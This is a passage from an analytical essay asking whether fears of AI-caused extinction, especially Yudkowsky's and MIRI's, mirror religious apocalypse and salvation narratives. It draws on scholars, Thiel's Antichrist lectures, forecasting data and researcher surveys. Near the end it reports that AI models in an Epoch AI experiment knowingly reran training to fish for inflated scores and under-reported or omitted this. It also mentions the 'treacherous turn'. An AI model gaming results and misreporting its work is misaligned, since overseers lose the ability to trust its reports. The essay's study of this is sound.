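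The memo on China addressed the objection that mattered most in Washington. In September, Axios quoted the US Treasury as saying, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Vinge had given the same reason in 1993 for expecting any ban to fail, and Yudkowsky had used a version of it in 2000 to explain why he was in a hurry.

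## Does the salvation critique apply to warnings of catastrophe?

In June 2023, just over two months after Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of AI development, Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that concern about AI risk had turned into a cult, and placed it in a long Western tradition of sects awaiting the end of the world. Andreessen promised salvation through AI in his own title and mocked Yudkowsky's circle for expecting the apocalypse, whereas earlier critics had mocked it for expecting heaven.

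Scholars of religion do not find it odd that the same circle could attract both jokes, because religious apocalypses usually contain both destruction and deliverance.

### Doom and paradise in one story

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books about robots with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In those texts, good people suffer in a world that evil controls. God will soon defeat evil, set up a perfect kingdom and give the faithful new, glorified bodies that will live for ever. Geraci found much the same story in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. There the enemy is the human body, which learns slowly and dies, and the evolution of technology takes God's place. People escape by copying their minds into machines, and powerful computers bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

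Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, so Geraci's comparison does not automatically cover people who expect AI to kill everyone. Later writers extended it. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) noted that some people expect AI to bring a violent end to humanity and others expect it to make humans godlike. They also described the anthropologist Beth Singler's argument that both expectations grow out of anxiety.

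The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named the whole family of ideas in their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced the bundle back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker made the related argument that the fear of a hostile superintelligence and the hope for an empire in space both belong to one ideology of technological salvation.

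Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, described the common pattern in six steps:

1. The present world is badly flawed.
2. A prophet warns that it is about to change.
3. People go through a period of trials.
4. The survival of humanity is in doubt.
5. A higher power intervenes.
6. A perfect world follows.

In the AI version of the salvation story, the flaw is our mortal bodies and the trials include mass unemployment. A misaligned superintelligence threatens to kill everyone, and the researcher who solves the alignment problem takes the place of the higher power.

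Thelot concluded that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That does not follow, because the pattern can fit a real danger as well as an imaginary one, so we can't use it to determine which kind AI is. One of Thelot's own examples of the fifth step is a story in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

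The six steps also mix the beliefs of different people. The prophecy in Thelot's AI version, that technology will free us from our bodies, is Kurzweil's, while the danger of extinction is Yudkowsky's main subject. To find out whether the salvation critique applies to the fear of catastrophe, one has to check the critique's claims against what particular people have said. Four of the five claims are about what people believe: that a break in history is near, that a superhuman power will cause it, that it will save people from death, and that a small group has a special role.

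### The break in history

The expectation of a sudden break has survived almost unchanged. Yudkowsky still thinks that creating a superintelligence would divide history in two and that this could happen within the lifetimes of people now alive, and he has changed his mind only about what would come afterwards.

Critics have good reason to be suspicious of warnings of AI catastrophe. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) compared the attempt to build AI with general human abilities to a millenarian project, because such AI always seems to lie in the future. Thelot cited a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of an apocalyptic event.

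The list proves less than it seems to, because it would contain only failures however dangerous the world was. If any prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to edit Wikipedia. The list does show that people often wrongly predict the end of the world. A new prediction is therefore very weak evidence by itself, and is only as credible as the argument for it.

Warnings of AI catastrophe also differ from ancient apocalypses in treating the break as something people can prevent. In ancient apocalypses, God has already decided what will happen. Geraci found a similar inevitability in Moravec and Kurzweil, who describe evolution as moving inexorably towards the singularity. Yudkowsky and Soares put the word "if" in the title of their book, and they call for a treaty to prevent the catastrophe. In 2022 Yudkowsky came close to treating everyone's death as certain, but he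 was forecasting how badly people would handle the problem, and he thought that different decisions could lead to a different result.

The fear of AI catastrophe still includes the singularitarian belief that a total break with the past is near, but not the belief that it is inevitable. Many people who worry about AI, including Christiano, do not even expect a single break.

### The superhuman power

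A superintelligence in these warnings has several of the powers that people once attributed to God. It understands far more than any human, it can remake the world, and nobody can resist it. Thelot compared it to the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition deceives humanity and gathers power before Christ returns. Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, closely fits that description.

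An even closer parallel is the idea that became famous as "Roko's basilisk". In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. The idea combines hell with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case he exists, and it frightened some readers badly. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea. But Yudkowsky and MIRI's case for a treaty does not rely on it.

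The argument for catastrophe relies on a machine that has no interest in people. The God of Revelation judges people, and the Antichrist wants them to worship him. The AI in the Riemann hypothesis story is trying to find a proof, and it kills people because it needs their atoms. It isn't punishing them for sin, and it would use the atoms in rocks the same way.

Yudkowsky explained the outlook behind this in *Beyond the Reach of God*, an October 2008 blog post. He had just described how he came to abandon his plan to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, and he wanted to understand why he had made the mistake of pursuing it. He decided that part of him had still believed everything would be all right in the end.

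Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and remembered asking God to look after the boy next door. As a child, he assumed God would step in to prevent anything terrible enough, though he didn't expect small favors such as having lemonade fetched from the refrigerator.

He got rid of this assumption with a thought experiment about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A cell with three living neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and every other cell is dead. These rules are enough to carry out any computation, so a large enough grid could in principle contain thinking beings. If someone ran such a grid on a computer, God could interfere with the computer, but even God could not change what the rules mathematically produce from a given starting position. The rules do not require fairness, so the result could include a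 tyrant who tortures innocent people and dies happy.

Yudkowsky thought that we live in this kind of world. He argued that many atheists have not fully accepted this, because they still feel that certain disasters are not allowed. Some trust democracy to prevent them, and others trust technology. He himself had once felt that human extinction was not allowed.

Yudkowsky applied a version of the salvation critique to himself. By his account, he had stopped believing in God as a boy but kept the feeling of protection that came with the belief.

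In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2024) called the resulting attitude "deep atheism". A shallow atheist only stops believing in a good God, while a deep atheist also stops trusting what people rely on in God's place, such as nature, tradition and the competence of those in charge. Carlsmith argued that if a perfectly good God made everything, whatever exists must somehow be good, even if nobody can see how. Without God, nothing guarantees that what exists is good. Shaking a box of sand will almost never produce a sandcastle, and if good things are as particular as sandcastles, we should not expect the universe to produce them by default.

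The deep atheist mistrusts intelligence for the same reason. In this view, a mind can use intelligence to get what it wants, but not to discover what to want. Carlsmith imagined an AI that at first wants paperclips, then studies moral philosophy and thanks the universe for teaching it about friendship and love. He suggested that anyone who counts on this is still trusting a kind of god. By that standard, Yudkowsky had such faith in 1996, and he later came to fear superintelligence because he lost that faith.

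I think this answers the charge that the fear has the same religious content as the hope, though it doesn't show whether the fear is accurate. Carlsmith acknowledged that a world nobody is looking after might still be fairly safe, and that a person who examined the evidence could conclude that their parents were sane and their civilisation competent. The comparison with sand also depends on what one values. If all that matters is that nobody suffers, almost any arrangement of the sand will do. And as Goertzel objected in 2010, nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random, so an AI trained on human writing is not much like a shaken box. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) explored a rival attitude, "optimistic cosmism", which gives weight to valuable features of the universe that nobody would have predicted.

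### Deliverance

*Beyond the Reach of God* is also good evidence for the other side. After arguing that nothing protects us, Yudkowsky ended by hoping that people might build something that would. If the future goes well, he wrote, we might make the part of the universe we can still affect "fair(er)". Children would still burn their fingers, but cars would never run them over. In his view, a superintelligence would not be frightened by a problem where a single mistake means death, and it would treat the harshness of the universe as one more problem to solve.

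In the same post, which is about living without God, Yudkowsky also advised readers to sign themselves and their families up for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Geraci counted the resurrection of the dead among the religious promises in Kurzweil's and Moravec's books, and cryonics is a version of that promise.

Yudkowsky's feelings about death were personal. His brother Yehuda died at nineteen, and Carlsmith quotes what Yudkowsky wrote afterwards, including his wish to "remake the pattern of a world that permits this". He still wanted deliverance from death after he lost faith that the singularity would bring it.

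The critics are right that the same person can hold both the fear and the hope, but they are wrong about how the two are related. In Revelation, destruction comes before paradise. Geraci and Robinson describe the Christian version as having two stages, with Jesus reigning on Earth for a thousand years before the world's final destruction and the creation of a New Jerusalem. They see the influence of this sequence in the belief that technology will first make the Earth a paradise and then replace biological life altogether.

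A believer in Revelation is certain that the destruction will lead to a perfect world, because the destruction is how that world arrives. For Yudkowsky, a superintelligence that kills everyone rules out a perfect world for humans, because nobody would be left to enjoy it. Thelot wrote that in both stories the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". But Yudkowsky and Soares think the catastrophe can be avoided, and that avoiding it is the only way to reach anything good.

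The religious sequence fits Yudkowsky's early hope much better than his later fear. The destruction in the "Shiva-Singularity" he imagined in 2000 had a purpose, but when he came to fear extinction, he stopped thinking it would serve one.

Apocalyptic believers also usually expect to come through the destruction themselves. Geraci and Robinson's symposium grew out of a conference in Bedford, England, in a garden that once belonged to the Panacea Society, a sect whose members believed the site was the original Garden of Eden. The last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012. She had spent most of her life waiting for Jesus to return, and expected to live in the garden for ever with him and the seventy or so members who had died before her.

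People who believe Yudkowsky's warning get nothing like this. If he is right and nobody acts, his readers die with everyone else, and cryonically frozen bodies are unlikely to survive a machine that takes the planet apart. Patheos' *AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination* criticizes this absence. In its account, apocalyptic literature originally offered people a way out of the dark, whereas talk about AI usually borrows the darkness without the way out.

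Someone can also hold the fear without the hope. A person who wants only to live a normal lifespan has good reason not to want to be killed by a machine, and doesn't need an opinion on uploading or cryonics. But for someone who counts all the people who might one day live in other galaxies, as Bostrom did in "Astronomical Waste", extinction is bad mostly because those people would never live. Gebru, Torres and Becker are right that the fear and the hope go together for such a person.

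### The people with a special role

Thelot's comparison of the AI researcher to a divine rescuer fits much of MIRI's history, from the "Last Program" of 2000 to the "pivotal act" of 2022. Yudkowsky's fiction has a similar theme. Carlsmith quotes the hero of his Harry Potter novel, who says he could never trust his parents' decisions because they were not sane enough. The character also thinks heroes are people who have nobody else to take final responsibility.

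Carlsmith was sympathetic to Yudkowsky, especially to his writing about death, but less sympathetic to this. He pointed out that one way to have no parents is to decide that everyone else is a child compared with you. He also thought constant vigilance takes a lot of effort. Whether to check something your parents have told you is safe depends on how likely you are to improve on their answer.

Deep atheism can make this worse. If human values are fragile, and small differences in values become disastrous when a powerful mind pursues them to the limit, then other people's values may be dangerous too. Someone who doesn't trust nature, machines, or other people will want to control the future alone. Carlsmith took up this problem in a sequel, *An even deeper atheism*, which starts from Robin Hanson's complaint that people worried about AI want too much control over the values that will shape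 the future.

Since 2024, however, MIRI has mostly asked other people to act. The treaty it proposes would need the consent of many politicians, so no vanguard of programmers could carry it out. MIRI's leaders still believe they noticed something important before almost everyone else did. That alone is not much of a religious trait, since anyone who gives an early warning believes the same, including the first doctor to notice an epidemic.

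The companies now building AI fit the salvation critique better. Gebru and Torres argued that people trying to build artificial general intelligence use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. A company casts itself as the rescuer and asks everyone else to trust it when it warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, then says it must build one before somebody less responsible does. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning until about 2002.

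Gebru and Torres urged researchers to stop trying to build a system that can supposedly do everything, and to work instead on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety tests. In practice this is close to what MIRI's treaty would require. Gebru and Torres would disagree with MIRI about almost everything else, including whether superintelligence is worth having one day. But some of the sharpest critics of the drive to build AGI also want to stop it, which makes it hard to argue that the campaign against AGI is part of that drive.

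Thelot also asked who gets to be saved. If only the rich can upload their minds or leave the planet, the technology sorts people as the Last Judgement would. This is a serious objection to some visions of the singularity, but it doesn't apply to a prediction that everybody dies.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who had helped to pay for Yudkowsky's institute and to found the Singularity Summit, gave the people warning about AI a different religious role, that of the Antichrist. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, beginning on 15 September 2025. According to recordings quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, he said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, but in the twenty-first would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta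 or Eliezer" (the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky).

Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives the argument in more detail. Thiel took from the Gospel of Matthew the idea that the Antichrist will come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon, and from one of Paul's letters the idea that he will promise "peace and safety". He argued that people who are terrified of AI, nuclear war or climate change will accept a world government to protect them, and that nobody will be able to escape it. Thiel called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, he said, they argue for world government to stop science. Arc reported that he considered "one world or not" to be the same question as "antichrist or Armageddon".

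Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and developed the theory in essays written with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal First Things. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) explained that the legionnaires in this theory are naive people, not necessarily wicked ones, who build the treaties and regulatory bodies that a future tyrant will take over. Thiel does not dismiss the dangers. First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist* describes AI and nuclear weapons as existential dangers, and warns of the "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the end.

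This is a reasonable worry without the theology. People who object to a treaty that covers every country have nowhere to go. Somebody would also have to monitor researchers to enforce the ban on developing better algorithms. A permanent world dictatorship could itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's 2002 definition, since it might drastically and permanently curtail humanity's potential. Supporters of a treaty therefore need to explain how anyone could end it or limit the power of those who enforce it.

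But Thiel exaggerated what his opponents want. MIRI's draft treaty would leave nearly all science alone, and it does not require a world government.

Several writers noticed how convenient the theory is for Thiel. Lichtenberg described his Antichrist as a composite of everyone who might constrain his investments, which include the surveillance company Palantir. Its convenience is a reason to examine the theory closely but does not refute it. Lichtenberg's other objection, which seems to me more important, is that if the people who want to regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, even unknowingly, nobody can have an honest argument with them about whether a particular regulation is a good idea.

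Thiel's lectures also show how easily opposing sides can be given the same religious role. Thelot cast the superintelligence as the Antichrist, while Thiel cast someone like those who want to prevent one. Paul mentions a mysterious force, the katechon, that holds the Antichrist back. Thiel thought the United States was the natural candidate, though he also thought it might become the Antichrist's own empire. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife noted that Paul never explains what this force is, so readers are free to supply their own. Anyone who shared Thelot's view of the superintelligence could say the katechon is MIRI's treaty. We can learn which side a writer is on from these choices, but very little about AI. The theologian Wolfgang Palaver objects to the whole idea of relying on a restraining empire, and his *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) traces the katechon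 to archaic religion rather than Christianity.

### Salvation, apocalypse and warning

Critics who call the fear of AI religious may be comparing it to a hope of salvation, a belief in an apocalypse or a prophet's warning, and one of these comparisons could be accurate even if the others are not.

Salvation is the weakest of them. If MIRI got everything it is asking for now and every government signed the treaty tomorrow, people would still die at the same rate and daily life would go on as before. Yudkowsky hopes for much more in the long run, but the campaign's immediate aim is to prevent a catastrophe, which is not much like promising heaven. Andreessen's essay and Altman's talk of having "anything else" we want are far closer to that promise.

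Whether the comparison with an apocalypse holds depends on what the word means. Geraci and Robinson point out that an apocalypse is properly a text in which God reveals something, and that most people now use the word for any end of the world, including one caused by nuclear war. In the popular sense, Yudkowsky expects an apocalypse if people build superintelligence, which is already clear from his book's title. In the older sense, the end of the world is also a judgement, which punishes the wicked and compensates the good for their suffering. The catastrophe Yudkowsky expects involves no judge and no punishment or reward.

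The third comparison is with prophets who warn people in the hope of being wrong. In the Bible, God sends Jonah to tell the city of Nineveh that it will be destroyed in forty days. The people believe him and change their ways, so God spares them. Jonah is furious that his prediction has failed. The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that keeps itself from coming true a "suicidal prophecy". The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that it would be unjust to laugh at alarmists when things turn out better than they predicted, since their warnings may be the reason.

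This fits MIRI's campaign much better than salvation does. It also explains why the campaign is hard to judge, since a warning that works looks the same afterwards as a false alarm. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence. Suppose also that the chance of extinction is 90% without a treaty and 10% with one if he is right, and zero either way if he is wrong. If the world goes without a treaty and survives, the probability that he was right falls from 50% to about 9%. If it signs the treaty and survives, the probability falls only to about 47%. We would therefore learn little about whether the danger was real unless we took the risk.

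Jonah's prediction had a date, but "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" can't be tested unless someone builds it, so a successful treaty could not prove it wrong. A treaty could disprove Yudkowsky's gloomier 2022 forecast that people would fail to stop in time. His critics can fairly ask him for evidence that does not require building superintelligent AI, such as what happens when developers try to control the systems they already have.

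A warning can also help bring about what it warns of. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He had a point, since Tallinn, the MIRI donor, was an early investor in DeepMind, and Musk co-founded OpenAI the year after he recommended Bostrom's book.

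## Is the fear, like the hope, explained by what people want to believe?

The fifth claim of the salvation critique, that people believe in the singularity because they wish it were true, is a debunking argument. It runs like this:

1. People long for deliverance from death and suffering.
2. That longing would lead some of them to believe in the singularity whether or not it was coming.
3. Their belief therefore deserves little trust.

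People clearly want to escape death, but it is harder to show that this desire leads them to believe in the singularity. Some singularitarians do give reason to suspect it. Kurzweil, for example, was born in 1948 and expects medicine to start keeping pace with ageing by 2029, when he will be 81.

The argument that people believe what they want to believe is weaker when the belief is that everyone will die. Wanting to live forever gives nobody a motive to conclude that a machine will kill them and their children within a few decades. If Yudkowsky had believed what he wanted to believe, he would have kept the views he held in 2000.

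This doesn't make the fear reliable. A nervous passenger doesn't want the plane to crash but still overestimates the chance that it will. People who worry about AI may be anxious by temperament, or may have imagined a disaster for so long that it now seems likely.

### What fear can offer

Critics can also repair the argument by attributing a different wish to people who warn about AI. In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted to ban it to get rich. He counted sincere believers in AI risk as Baptists, and executives who hoped regulation would protect them from competitors as bootleggers. He added that some of the Baptists were also bootleggers, since AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers".

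Such a belief can bring more than money. People who think AI will probably kill everyone can see themselves as among the few who understand the most important fact in history. The belief gives them a purpose and friends who share it. If the idea spreads, those who held it early gain status, and donors pay for their work. None of these rewards depends on the belief being true. Muehlhauser had admitted that a charge of this kind was partly true of him.

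The repaired argument is much better than the original, but it makes a more specific prediction than its supporters usually notice. It implies that people who want importance and purpose will be drawn to an enormous danger that they in particular can prevent. *Creating Friendly AI* fits this very well, with its world-changing machine and its hope that the outcome would never be in doubt. But in 2022 Yudkowsky thought that everyone would probably die whatever he did, which is hard to square with the prediction. That belief could still offer a reward, such as the grim satisfaction of having been right, but if some reward can be found in any belief, the desire for one doesn't explain why someone holds this belief in particular.

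The rewards also came late. Yudkowsky expected to lose status among AI researchers when he announced that he did not know how to build a safe AI. The bestseller and the advertising budget were more than fifteen years away. These rewards can't explain why he adopted the belief, though they may help explain why he and others have kept it. Anyone who has given twenty years, a salary and most of their friendships to a cause would find it painful to conclude that the danger had always been small.

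People who aren't afraid can also have motives for what they believe. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial reason not to conclude that governments should stop them. If motives like these were enough to dismiss a belief, we would have to dismiss his too, and we would have no opinions left to go on.

### What a belief's origins can show

Suppose you think a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and then learn that a clever person believes it. If she is twice as likely to believe it when it is true as when it is false, your odds should double from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability to 33%. Now suppose someone shows you that she would have believed it either way. Her opinion no longer counts as evidence, so you go back to 20%, but not to zero, because her having a bad reason doesn't tell you that the claim is false.

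So the more we rely on the believer, the more a debunking argument should lower our confidence. We can check for ourselves that a machine built only to find a proof would do better with more computers, but we can't check in the same way whether researchers will solve alignment in time, or whether the chance of extinction is 90% or 10%. The answers to those questions are judgements, and a motive can greatly distort a judgement without causing a visible error. Suspicion about motives should therefore reduce our confidence in Yudkowsky's near-certainty much more than in the individual steps of his argument.

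The literature on superintelligence could also be lopsided even if every argument in it were honest. For many years, most people who wrote about the subject at length did so because the idea already excited or frightened them, and people who thought it was nonsense mostly spent their time on other things.

The remedy is to look for critics who address the claim itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) criticised the believers' assumptions about growth. He was willing to suppose that AI might approach human intelligence, but doubted that it would then improve itself until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite in 18. Thorstad compared this with a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in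 2026. Enthusiasts later used the same kind of formula to predict the date of the singularity.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt was that good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by putting in enough extra money and labour to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. He argued that AI researchers would run into the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from who is working on them.

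He also pointed out that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If a machine can do nine-tenths of a job instantly but can't speed up the rest, the job gets only ten times faster. These reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion don't depend on what Good or Yudkowsky wanted to be true, and researchers could measure whether they apply.

### Do forecasters expect AI just in time to save them?

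People have tried to test the original debunking argument. If forecasters want AI to rescue them from death, they should expect it to arrive before they die. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, partly after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly had heard from Rodney Brooks that Maes once looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy, and the dates matched for everyone, but nobody kept the data.

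Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on a larger scale in a section of *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* headed "Nerds Don't Get Raptured". Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. For 55 of those, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live. If the law held exactly, each forecaster would have predicted AI for the end of their own life. Only twelve of the 55, or 22%, gave a date within five years of their estimated death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the forecaster's death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have been that close by chance.

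But someone who hopes to be rescued has no reason to prefer the last possible moment over next year, and Kelly's own small search found many people who expected AI at some point in their lifetimes. A better test is whether older people, who have less time left, predict a shorter wait. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between the forecasters' ages and the number of years they expected to wait.

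These results are good evidence that fear of dying does not determine when people expect human-level AI. They are weaker evidence about when people expect the singularity, since human-level AI would not save anyone's life by itself. AI Impacts acknowledged that the law might still hold for predictions of mind uploading, the kind Maes had looked at.

Armstrong and Sotala did find one suspicious pattern. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1950s or the 2000s. A forecaster who names such a date can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. That motive would be a wish for status, so the pattern supports the repaired argument better than the original. But it does so only weakly, because twenty years is also a natural guess for someone who honestly thinks human-level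 AI is possible and has no idea how to build it.

### The spreadsheet error

The paper's most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column the paper had apparently used described how each forecaster arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared both with and without that label, so the paper had partly compared people with themselves.

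Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups did differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The people trying to build artificial general intelligence were the most likely to say that it was a decade or two away. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but people who think AGI is near are also more likely to work on it, and the table can't distinguish between these explanations. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who predict AI in public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Again, publicity may encourage early predictions, or people who expect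 AI soon may seek publicity.

The Singularity Institute announced the paper in its December 2012 newsletter. The online copy now has a note saying that the paper's findings "are based on a dataset error", which is too sweeping. The test of forecasters' lifespans didn't use the faulty column, and the cluster at 16 to 25 years remains when all the predictions are pooled. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) also defended the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, since they disagree widely and many of their past predictions have failed.

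Sotala worked for the Singularity Institute and Armstrong for Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so the people who ran the test and largely rejected the charge of wishful thinking belonged to the circle that critics had accused of it. They also published their data, which allowed Grace to correct them.

### What other AI researchers think

In October 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They invited about 20,000 people and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of roughly 15%. They asked about extinction in three ways, each with a different random group. When they asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5%, and it was the same when they limited the question to the next hundred years. When they asked how likely this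 outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%.

That makes no sense if the numbers are precise estimates. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general. Most of the researchers probably made up a figure when asked, having never worked one out before. People with strong opinions may also have been more willing to reply.

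Still, between 38% and 51% of those who answered, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Few of them can have been Extropians in the 1990s, and they earn their living from AI, so wishful thinking would tend to lower their estimates. The survey makes it hard to explain concern about extinction as a peculiarity of one former mailing list. It does not support Yudkowsky's near-certainty, which is as far from the median researcher's view as from complete confidence that nothing will go wrong.

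### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known researchers to have become worried after spending their careers outside AI safety. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did.

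His reason came from his own research, not from Vinge or the Extropians. He had been trying to make computers work more like brains, and came to suspect that digital networks already had a decisive advantage. Thousands of copies of the same network can each learn from different data, then share the numbers inside them to combine what they have learned. People can only pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing.

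But the idea that a superintelligence might be dangerous was not new to Hinton. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom describes the two men meeting at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said then that human-level AI would come no sooner than 2070, and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" about controlling what happened. When Bostrom asked why he carried on with the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". By 2023 he had changed his mind about how soon human-level AI would arrive much more than about whether it would be safe.

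Bengio had also heard the case for concern years before he acted on it. He had read Stuart Russell's warnings and signed the 2015 open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference. ChatGPT convinced him that there was less time than he had thought. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and in May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He later wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that work which gives them their sense of worth might cause a catastrophe.

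So Hinton and Bengio are not wholly independent witnesses. Both concluded from their own expertise that AI was advancing quickly, but they had met the argument about its dangers in a form that Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky had developed. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had discovered the argument separately. This matters less for the debunking argument, which is about motives. Both men already had as much status as their field can give, and their new belief meant thinking worse of the work that had earned it. They may have welcomed the attention they received afterwards, but they did not need to predict extinction to get a hearing.

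LeCun, the third prizewinner, has the same expertise and has called such fears ridiculous. Anyone who cites the two worried prizewinners as evidence but leaves him out is choosing experts for their conclusions. Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% in December 2024, which would still be an extraordinary risk to take but is well below Yudkowsky's estimate.

### Claims that people can now test

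When most of these arguments began, people could do little to test them. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about the future of AI are really subjective, philosophical disagreements about how technology has changed and will change society, rather than about the technology itself. That fairly describes the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Goertzel in 2010. It is less true of today's disputes, because researchers can now test parts of the case for an intelligence explosion on existing systems.

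Good's argument depends on a machine that can design better machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether current models could invent a new way of training AI without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) explains that the group chose a recent method, devised by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The group then gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the method, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips, and asked them to devise a method that worked as well.

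Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol achieved 35% of its improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch accounted for how much Sol's technique slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models, probably trained on the original paper, did better but still could not fully match the human method, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was "far from automating AI R&D", though they said models from a year earlier would have scored much worse.

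The experiment also produced some evidence about honesty. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and their written reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention its own. A superintelligence that wanted a good score instead of a good method would be a serious problem, but these models were so bad at hiding what they had done that Epoch caught them by reading their notes.

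A month later, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of AI's effect on research inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplied it by roughly 1.7.

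The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. A small experiment by two METR researchers, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), points in the same direction. They randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Anthropic model and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model needed only about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight.

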